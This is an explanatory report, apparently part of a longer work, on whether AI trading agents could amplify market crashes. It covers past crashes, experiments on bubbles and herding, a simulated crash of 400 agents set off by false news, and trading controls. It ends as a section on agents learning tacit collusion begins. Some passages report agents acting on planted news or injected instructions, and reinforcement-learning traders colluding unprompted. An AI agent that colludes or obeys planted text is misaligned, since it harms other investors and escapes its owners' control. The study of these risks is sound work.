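Suppose a company reports bad news and thousands of agents, many of them running on the same model, read it within minutes. They reach similar conclusions and place similar sell orders. Few buyers are ready, so the price falls further than the news justifies. Agents that follow trends then sell because the price has fallen, as do agents trading with borrowed money, whose losses have left them with too much debt relative to their remaining funds.

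An agent that buys $5,000 of shares with $1,000 of its owner's money and $4,000 of borrowed money has leverage of five times. If the price falls 1%, the agent has $4,950 of shares and $950 of its owner's money, so its leverage rises to 5.2 times. To get back to five times, it has to sell $200 of shares, or 4% of its original holding. In general, an agent that keeps its leverage at $L$ has to sell a fraction $(L-1)x$ of its original holding when the price falls by a fraction $x$.

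Those sales push the price down again. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of $b$%, an initial fall of $s$ grows to

$$s(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-b}.$$

With $b$ at 0.4, a 2% fall becomes 3.3%. But $b$ also depends on liquidity. Market makers can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't, so they lower their bids or stop buying. If liquidity halves, the same sales move the price twice as far, $b$ rises to 0.8, and the 2% fall becomes 10%. If $b$ reaches 1, the fall continues until the agents run out of shares to sell or new buyers arrive.

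### August 2007 and May 2010

From 7 to 9 August 2007, many US funds that picked shares with statistical models lost a lot of money, although the S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode, thought a large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Other funds held many of the same shares because they used similar data and methods. The sale moved prices against them, so they cut their positions too.

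Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Without leverage, it lost about 6.9% in three days and regained about 5.9% on the fourth. The quick recovery suggests that the price moves had little to do with news about the companies. Funds that had borrowed heavily lost much more, and those that sold on the third day missed the recovery.

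In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a single large seller was enough to start the selling. According to US regulators, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

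In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, as almost nobody was willing to keep what they bought. The Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 9% at its lowest point and about 3% at the end of the day. A five-second trading halt stopped the fall in the futures, but many other buyers had also withdrawn, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Researchers still disagree about how much the big sale mattered. A British trader later admitted to placing fake orders in the same market that day.

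Neither episode involved language models. In 2007, funds came to hold similar shares without copying each other, and agents that share a model could do the same. The 2010 crash shows that heavy trading can hide a lack of real buyers, so a market with many active agents is not necessarily liquid.

### Do language models create bubbles?

Two experiments using nearly the same market seem to give opposite answers. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models mostly traded close to an asset's true value, while *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reported that agents chased rising prices and produced bubbles.

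In both studies, 20 copies of one model traded shares in one asset through a series of auctions. Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each round, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, and cash earned 5%. The organisers bought back every share at the end. A share was therefore worth 14 units in every round, which is the average payment of 0.7 divided by 0.05. Henning and colleagues ran 30 rounds and also had people trade in 19 similar markets. Ouyang and Sui ran 20 rounds after three practice rounds and tested 14 models.

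Both studies report the average squared gap between the price and 14. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in units of money.

| Traders | Study | Typical gap from the true value of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 4.2 |
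| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| People (average price) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |

The results conflict much less than the papers' conclusions do. In each study some models priced the share almost perfectly and others did not. Henning and colleagues compared the models with people, whose prices were so far off that almost any model would look sensible by comparison. Even the worst model in Ouyang and Sui's study had about half the error of the human markets. The choice of models explains much of the remaining difference, since GPT-4o priced the share well and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did not.

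Ouyang and Sui also asked agents to forecast prices. After the price rose by 10%, agents forecast a return over the next ten rounds that was about six percentage points higher, although the share's value never changed. They traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. This can inflate a bubble, because a price rise leads to higher forecasts, which lead to more buying. But Ouyang and Sui go too far when they conclude that agents don't use the known value to anchor their expectations. DeepSeek V3 could hardly have kept the price within a few hundredths of 14 without using that value.

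Prompts also affected the size of bubbles. Those designed to suppress trend-chasing and similar habits made bubbles smaller, and those designed to encourage these habits made them larger. An owner who tells an agent to follow trends could therefore override any tendency the model has to trade sensibly.

These markets are a very easy test of whether agents can value a share. An agent can find the right price with a single division, which is impossible for a real company. Economists have also written about this type of experiment since 1988, so it may appear in the models' training data. Ouyang and Sui banned borrowing, so their agents could not face the forced selling that helps turn a fall into a crash. All the models in the table are now old. Llama 3.3 did far better than Llama 3.1, which gives some hope for newer models, but a current model might still chase trends when the true value is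 unknown.

### Do agents follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which financial professionals traded an asset that could turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal, correct 70% of the time, that the asset's value had gone up (white) or down (blue). Traders could also see the price and the earlier trades.

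Hansen and Lee asked each agent what it would do with each possible signal. They counted a decision as herding if the agent would trade in the same direction as most earlier traders whichever signal it received. In one version of the experiment, everyone knew that the asset's value had changed. In the other, the chance of a change was 15%, and the market maker who set the price did not know whether the value had changed.

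| Decision | People, change certain | Models, change certain | People, change uncertain | Models, change uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow the crowd on either signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Stay out on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, but not because they judged the crowd to be wrong. In one round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the earlier trades out of its reasoning. Those traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue.

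Those trades were very informative, because a trader with a signal knew that the value had changed and that each earlier trader had a 95% chance of having a signal too. If traders without signals buy, sell and wait equally often, each purchase multiplies the odds of a value of 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Four purchases and one sale make the odds about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal cuts them to 4.9 to 1, so the asset is still worth about 83 on average, and the agent should have bought at 62 despite its blue signal.

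When a change was uncertain, following the crowd would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee guided agents toward profit-maximising decisions, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Owners who want to make money therefore have a strong reason to build agents that herd. Herding can make prices more accurate when the earlier traders were right. But the first two signals would both be wrong 9% of the time, and agents that follow each other could then push the price the wrong way.

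The larger limitation for agents that trade on public information is that the experiment gave traders separate private signals. An agent that ignored the crowd and followed its own signal would therefore often disagree with its neighbours. Agents that all read the same earnings report have the same signal, so they can ignore each other and still send the same order. Hansen and Lee's result is good evidence that those models did not copy others by default, but weak evidence that agents' trades would differ after public news.

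Models can also share mistakes. When Hansen and Lee made green the good signal and red the bad one, agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the rate fell to 50.8%, and in 25% of decisions agents would have bought on bad news and sold on good news. The models had presumably learned from human writing to associate green with good. Similar associations in financial news could make many agents misread the same announcement. The next section describes a simulated crash with 400 agents.

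### How alike are different models?

Using models from several companies may not make agents' trades very different. When a change in value was uncertain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 all bought on a white signal and sold on a blue one in 100% of decisions, so all three would have placed the same order if given the same signal. They differed more when everyone knew that the value had changed. Llama 3 then followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37%, mostly because Claude 3.5 often traded on one signal and stayed out on the other.

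Evidence from outside finance also suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies. If this also applies to reading financial news, switching to better models could make agents more alike.

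Even a weak correlation matters when there are many agents. Suppose $n$ agents each buy or sell an amount $a$, with equal chances of either, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is $\rho$. The typical size of their combined net order is

$$N = a\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

For 1,000 agents that each trade $1,000:

| Correlation between two agents | Typical net order |
|---|---|
| 0 | $32,000 |
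| 0.01 | $105,000 |
| 0.1 | $318,000 |
| 0.5 | $707,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 |

At a correlation of 0.1 between agents' trades, the whole group's combined net order is ten times as large as it would be if the agents were independent. Someone who compared agents in pairs could easily miss this danger, because any two make the same trade only 55% of the time and so look almost independent.

Mixing different models in a market sometimes reduces mispricing. When Ouyang and Sui put DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini in the same market, mispricing was well below that of GPT-4o Mini alone. In some other pairings, mispricing was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with six models each. Prices stayed near the true value in two and formed a bubble in the third.

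### Reinforcement learners in a run

Reinforcement-learning traders may be more dangerous than language-model agents when investors have a reason to leave before everyone else. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues at the European Central Bank and elsewhere, describes a simulation in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Investors using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound, whereas those using language models never withdrew in that case.

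Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the *hot stove effect*, in which one bad experience stops a learner from trying something again. In an invented example, leaving the fund always pays $1.00. Staying pays $1.05 if most others stay, but only $0.50 if most leave and the fund has to sell its investments cheaply. The program starts with an estimate of $1.00 for both choices, and after each attempt it moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the result:

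$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times (\text{payoff} - Q_{\text{old}}).$$

Early in training, all the programs choose at random, so in some rounds most of them leave. One such round lowers a program's estimate for staying to $0.95. Leaving now has the higher estimate, so the program leaves and gets no new information about what staying would pay. If it later tries staying, most other programs have probably learned to leave too, so it gets $0.50 again.

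The language models instead coordinated poorly when the fund's investments were neither strong nor weak, when the best choice depended on what others would do. Their withdrawals were hard to predict, which would make it difficult for a fund to know how much cash to keep.

The simulation is a simplified game, and a real trading firm would probably train its programs differently. More experimentation or higher starting estimates might prevent the trap. Still, the two types of AI behaved very differently given the same goal and situation, so safety tests on one type are weak evidence about the other.

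### Could agents steady a market instead?

Agents could also make crashes less likely. An agent adds liquidity whenever it offers to buy while others are selling, and it can profit by doing so if it knows roughly what the share is worth. The value investors in Lopez-Lira's simulation mostly bought when the price was too low. Hansen and Lee argue that wider use of AI in trading could reduce the bubbles caused by people following the crowd.

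Owners' instructions also make agents differ. Agents in DXRG's first fleet once rushed into the same memecoin, but usually some bought while others sold, even though they shared a model. The fair comparison is with people, who also panic and chase the same popular shares, so replacing 1,000 nervous investors with 1,000 similar agents might make a market calmer.

These benefits may fail during a crash, when they matter most. Agents in DXRG's second fleet typically used five times leverage, and the exchange's software closes such a position after a large enough loss, whatever the owner's instructions. If most agents have bet on rising prices, as this fleet's agents did, a crash can force them to sell at the same time even if their strategies are very different. An agent also needs spare cash and its owner's permission to buy during a crash, and no rule requires an ordinary investor's agent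 to keep buying.

### The risk now and the risk ahead

The money in retail agents' accounts is still tiny compared with the US stock market. Robinhood's agentic accounts held just over $250 million in October 2026, while hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of US shares change hands on a normal day. If every one of those accounts sold everything at once, the sales would add less than 0.1% to a day's trading. The danger is greater for a small company. If 1% of the money were used to buy a stock with $5 million of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule used earlier implies a price rise of about 1.4%.

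Large financial firms could do much more damage, but the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, reported little evidence that they were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. The committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, said one main reason was that firms thought the systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk.

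This need not contradict the estimate, cited by Anand and colleagues, that trading algorithms based on machine learning already account for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. The Committee was discussing more advanced systems, such as generative and agentic AI, while much of that 60–70% probably comes from programs with narrow tasks, such as splitting a large order into small ones. Those programs are not new, and they can cause crashes too, as in 2010.

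In October, the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey that covered how much independence firms give their agents. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so those two firms may not use their agents for trading, and the results describe only the firms that took part.

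The Committee expects the risk to grow, potentially rapidly. It said in April that adoption could speed up once better technology changes how firms weigh the costs and benefits. It also warned that firms' incentives may not protect the market. A firm keeps the profit from a faster agent, even if many such agents together make prices more prone to sharp moves, which harms everyone. The Committee therefore asked for more work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

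That month the Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what AI would do. Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, made the argument in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen market selloffs, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. Breeden (2026) returned to the subject in June at a conference in Portugal, in *Agents of change*. She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could increase volatility when markets are under stress, especially if they drift from their original goals, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She also acknowledged that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

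The Bank of England was more worried about the technology itself by 26 November, when it published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The report noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Committee still regarded the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited. It also pointed out that many agents could put pressure on a market even if each one worked as intended.

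Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, warned more specifically that month that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of liquidity and collude. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning on 12 November. More than two years earlier, in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Hall had raised the possibility that AI models could harm financial stability. On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned of herd-like trading by AI models, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

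These officials are warning about what could happen if agents gain more money and independence, and none cites a crash that language-model agents have already caused. The Bank is now trying to test the danger through Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. The most useful version would let those agents borrow and let their trading partners stop trading, since forced selling and a lack of buyers caused much of the damage in 2007 and 2010.

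## What happens when false news reaches many agents at once?

A single false report could make many language-model agents sell the same shares within minutes. In one simulated market with 400 agents, a fake headline caused a crash every time. The simulation is fairly crude, and its agents had far more money invested in one small company than real agents probably do. But false reports moved real markets long before these agents existed.

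### Two hoaxes before language models

In August 2000, Mark Jakob was losing money on a bet against Emulex, a Californian maker of computer networking equipment. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), he had borrowed and sold 3,000 shares at about $80 each, and the price had since risen to $113. On 24 August, Jakob emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had recently worked. In it, he claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company was correcting its earnings and that the SEC was investigating it.

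Several news organisations republished the release the next day, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. The share price then fell by almost $61 in 16 minutes, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. The shares fell as low as $43 before Nasdaq halted trading and were back at about $105 within a week, according to E-Commerce Times' *Arrest Made in High-Tech Stock Hoax*. People who had sold near the bottom missed the recovery, and the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million.

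On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED reported a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500.

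Software's share of that fall is uncertain. Trading programs could already read digital news feeds from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters, according to Fortune's *tweet retreat did high frequency reading crash the market* (2013). But DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on AP's own news wire. A program that read only news wires would therefore not have seen it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) blame automated systems that traded before anyone checked the headline. However, human traders, or programs that reacted only to falling prices, could have caused much the same fall.

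### How three models respond to a false report

Wang and Saxena tested how newer models respond to such reports. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 market snapshots each, and repeated every snapshot three times. In each snapshot, the model held 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and was given recent prices and its profit or loss. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting. The model had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold.

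The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes: the two above, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
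| AP tweet, without Obama's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of their 300 shares. The headline clearly caused Luna's sales, since Luna never traded without one. Other bad news had a similar effect. After a report of a lower profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

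Luna did much better on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation. It may have trusted the Emulex release because that appeared to come from the company itself. The models could not look for confirmation in the test, so a real agent with web search might sell less often.

For the main test, Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name in the 2013 tweet with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, compared with 96% in the main test. When it did not sell, its response usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have recalled the event, although naming a former president as the current one may also have made the report less believable. Either way, the lower selling rate would not have carried over to a new hoax. Look-ahead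 bias can therefore make an agent look safer in a test, just as it can make one look more profitable.

Selling on a doubtful report can make sense for a single agent. Suppose a true report would cut the price by 8%, while selling now and buying back later costs 0.2%. An agent that can sell at the current price comes out ahead on average if the report has more than a 2.5% chance of being true. When hundreds of agents try to sell at once, most of them can't get the current price.

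### Other tests of misleading news

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a follow-up with about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, in which fabricated news changed an agent's order in 62% of cases. Text containing new instructions for the agent changed its order in only 14%. An agent's owner has told it to act on news, but it has good reason to ignore instructions from a stranger.

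True news would also have changed many of the agents' orders, so the 62% does not measure how gullible they were. A better test would mix true and false reports and measure how well agents tell them apart. The main agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, but larger models helped only partly. Fabricated facts still changed 93% of GPT-4o's orders, and GPT-5 did no better. The overall rate was still 74% when several agents debated the news, but it fell to 9% when agents reported to a central one.

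In backtests, *TradeTrap* (2025) found that false news lowered one agent's returns and left another's stable. The second agent still relied on the false stories, but its design limited what it could do with them.

An agent can be vulnerable to false news even if it doesn't profit from true news. The agents in Wang's benchmark gained little from reading headlines, but they gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Most ordinary headlines probably matter little to the share price, and a false report of fraud is much more likely than one of these to make an agent sell everything.

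### A simulated crash

To see what happens when many agents respond like this, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market with one share, worth exactly $100. The price changes every second according to this rule:

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \lambda_t\left[80\,(100 - P_t) + A_t\right] + \varepsilon_t$$

$P_t$ is the price and $A_t$ is the net number of shares that the agents and any other large seller buy (negative if they sell). The term $80(100 - P_t)$ represents value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The price impact $\lambda_t$ starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when the price has been volatile. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is random noise of about a cent.

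One agent that sells 300 shares in a calm market lowers the price by 12 cents. The value traders then close about 3% of the gap each second, so half of it is gone after roughly 21 seconds. Later sales lower the price more, because the same order can move it by up to 60 cents once the market has become volatile.

Each simulated agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, with different agents deciding at different moments. Wang and Saxena chose this interval by timing TradingAgents, which took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. The simulated agents buy and sell at the rates the researchers had measured for each model in similar situations, rather than running the model itself.

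With no agents, the fake SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed. The Emulex release also crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The AP tweet had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

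The price rule explains most of this. Value traders can absorb steady selling only if the price falls far enough that they buy at the same rate. Dividing the selling rate by 80 gives the necessary fall in dollars, which is also the percentage fall because the share is worth $100.

| Source of selling | Shares sold per second | Fall needed to absorb it | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
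| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents caused a deeper fall than their average selling rate would suggest, probably because each sold its whole position in one order and several orders sometimes arrived within a few seconds. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, but 400 still did.

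After the headline, the owners of 400 agents were 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who had bet that the price would fall, as Jakob did, could have profited without breaking into any agent.

### Crashes without false news

The agents could also deepen a price fall when nobody was trying to deceive them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a large sale lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents, about as much as in the 2010 Flash Crash, and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. These agents often sold after a large fall if they were already losing money, so the first drop led to further sales.

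The price fell further, by 35.9%, when the 400 agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, because they sold again before value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. Faster models therefore do not necessarily make agents safer.

Luna agents made no difference to this crash, because they did not trade on price changes alone. But when Wang and Saxena gave Luna agents a mix of investing styles, the momentum traders among them sold as the price fell, and the fall grew from 9.2% to 12.7%.

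The results for Gemini are much less certain. It bought some dips and sold others, and the simulation relied on only nine answers for each market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned a smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, resampling changed the depth of the larger crash much less, with a range of 15.8% to 18.1%.

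### Which controls stopped the crashes?

Wang and Saxena tested three controls on the agents. An automatic halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model. Hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A source check prevented agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The researchers also modelled Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares.

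The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

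The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The pause rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. Because the average falls along with the price, a gradual drop can avoid a pause. For example, if the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. For most smaller companies, US exchanges allow a 10% move, which makes a pause even less likely.

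The automatic halt worked because it reacted to a much smaller fall. Its threshold was three times the typical movement in a quiet minute, or roughly 0.2% in this market. Two agents selling in quick succession could trigger it, and the remaining agents then had to wait.

Hard limits worked well against the large sales because DeepSeek agents mostly sold after they had lost money, which is when the loss limit stopped them. The limits worked less well against the false headline because many agents sold before they had lost anything. With hard limits alone, 6% of the runs with the false headline still crashed.

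It also mattered a great deal that the limit made an agent stop trading rather than sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a *stop-loss*, which sells automatically after a set loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each forced sale pushed other agents past their own 3% threshold. A stop-loss may protect one small account, but it is dangerous if hundreds of agents use the same one.

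The source check had no effect on agents that reacted to prices, and it was fragile even against false news. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only who published a report would probably have let all four real hoaxes through, since they came from a hacked news account, accounts posing as genuine ones and a press-release service.

Automatic halts can also stop trading unnecessarily. In a calm hour, 400 Gemini agents set off an average of 2.4 halts, or about 24 minutes without trading. A less sensitive threshold reduced the average to 1.5 halts. Real share prices jump suddenly more often than the simulated one did, so false alarms would probably be more common outside the simulation.

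In the simulation, halts protected owners even when the bad news was true. When the share's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled close to the new value. But an owner whose agent was the only one without a halt could sell before the rest, so owners may not choose this protection for themselves.

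### How realistic is the simulation?

The simulated agents had much more money to invest than real ones. Each held $30,000 of one company's stock, so 400 of them held $12 million. Matching that would take about 7,000 Robinhood agentic accounts of $1,700 each, all invested entirely in that company.

By the square-root rule used earlier, the simulated market resembles a share with about $7 million of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2%. Few companies that small are likely to have $12 million of agents' money in their shares. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, or about 18% of the money in all such accounts.

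The value traders are unrealistic in two opposite ways. Professional firms might buy much faster than the price rule allows, especially once they knew a report was false. Doubling the value traders' buying stopped the headline from crashing a market with 200 agents, but not one with 400. But the simulated value traders know the share's true value and never stop buying. During the Emulex hoax, buyers could not be sure what the company was worth, and the price fell by more than half.

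Real agents also differ more in their timing. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Mixing the three models helped less, because the headline still crashed the market in every run with 400 agents.

Using recorded answers does not seem to have distorted the results. In a check with 10,003 live decisions, Luna was given prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with recorded answers. But these agents still traded only one share and had no way to investigate the headline. The number of agents needed for a crash is therefore a poor guide to real markets, but the danger that many agents will sell their whole positions within a few minutes is plausible.

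### False stories that last

A false story can also keep a price wrong for a long time without causing a crash. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language-model agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The agents received an estimate of the share's value, which jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. With ordinary market commentary, the agents kept the price closer to the true value than the random traders did.

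The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When the estimate was $120 and the price was $100, an agent that believed the comments would think the share was worth about $94 and sell when it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

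This was a very severe test because the comments never disagreed and told agents to trade on the lower value. The agents may therefore have been following instructions as much as believing a claim. But the result reveals a weakness in trading halts that react to sharp falls, because a price that drifts slowly away from its true value might never trigger one.

Ross and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the more capable ones responded more alike, after accounting for their shared reaction to mispricing. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, which fits the earlier evidence on shared mistakes.

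### Missing controls in published designs

Wang and Saxena looked for protections in 15 published trading-agent designs, selected from 127 candidate papers. None of the 15 papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model, and none requires agents both to record where news came from and to confirm it with a second source. Fourteen of the designs use news, so one widely published false report could reach nearly all of them.

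A paper may leave out a control that the system has, so the researchers also examined the released code, which was available for seven designs. None of the seven enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. This is less alarming because they are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker. The danger is that someone connects one to a brokerage account and assumes it has the protections described in the paper. The QuantAgent paper, for example, describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

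The review did not test commercial products, and brokers may impose their own limits. Before submitting the study, Wang and Saxena sent their ratings to the first author for each of the 15 designs. StockAgent's first author replied that the design did not account for these issues and that the team would improve it.

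## Can trading agents learn to collude without being told to?

Reinforcement-learning traders can learn to collude without being told to, at least in simulated markets. They place smaller orders than they would if they were competing, which raises their joint profit and makes prices less accurate. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because the traders hold back from competing without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Language-model agents have kept prices high in experiments selling goods, but there is little evidence that they collude when trading.

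### Two traders and a $10 gap

Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $50 is worth $60. Each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and everyone pays the final price. If one trader buys $x$ shares and the other buys $y$, the first earns

$$\left[10 - 0.01(x+y)\right]x.$$

| What the traders do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 each | $56.67 | $1,111 each |
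| Both hold back | 250 each | $55.00 | $1,250 each |
| One defects | 375 and 250 | $56.25 | $1,406 and $938 |

When both traders buy 333 shares, neither can gain by changing only their own order. Both would earn more if each bought 250, because each trader's purchases raise the price the other pays. But if one buys 250, the other earns the most by buying 375, so in a single round neither has a reason to buy only 250.

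Repetition can change that, because the other trader can respond to defection by competing. The defector gains $156 once, but then earns $139 less in each round of competition than it would have earned with restraint. Two such rounds are enough to make defection unprofitable if the traders value the next rounds almost as much as the current one. If the competition would last forever, restraint is the better choice for any trader that values a dollar in the next round at more than about 53 cents today.

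The two traders' extra profit comes from the people who sell to them, who receive $55 a share instead of $56.67. The price also ends up $5 below the share's true value, compared with $3.33 under competition, so other investors learn less about that value from the price.

The traders can't see each other's orders, so they have to use the price to detect defection. A defector pushes the price up by an extra $1.25. That is obvious if other people's random trades typically move the price by 10 cents, but nearly impossible to notice if they typically move it by $5.

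### A simulated market

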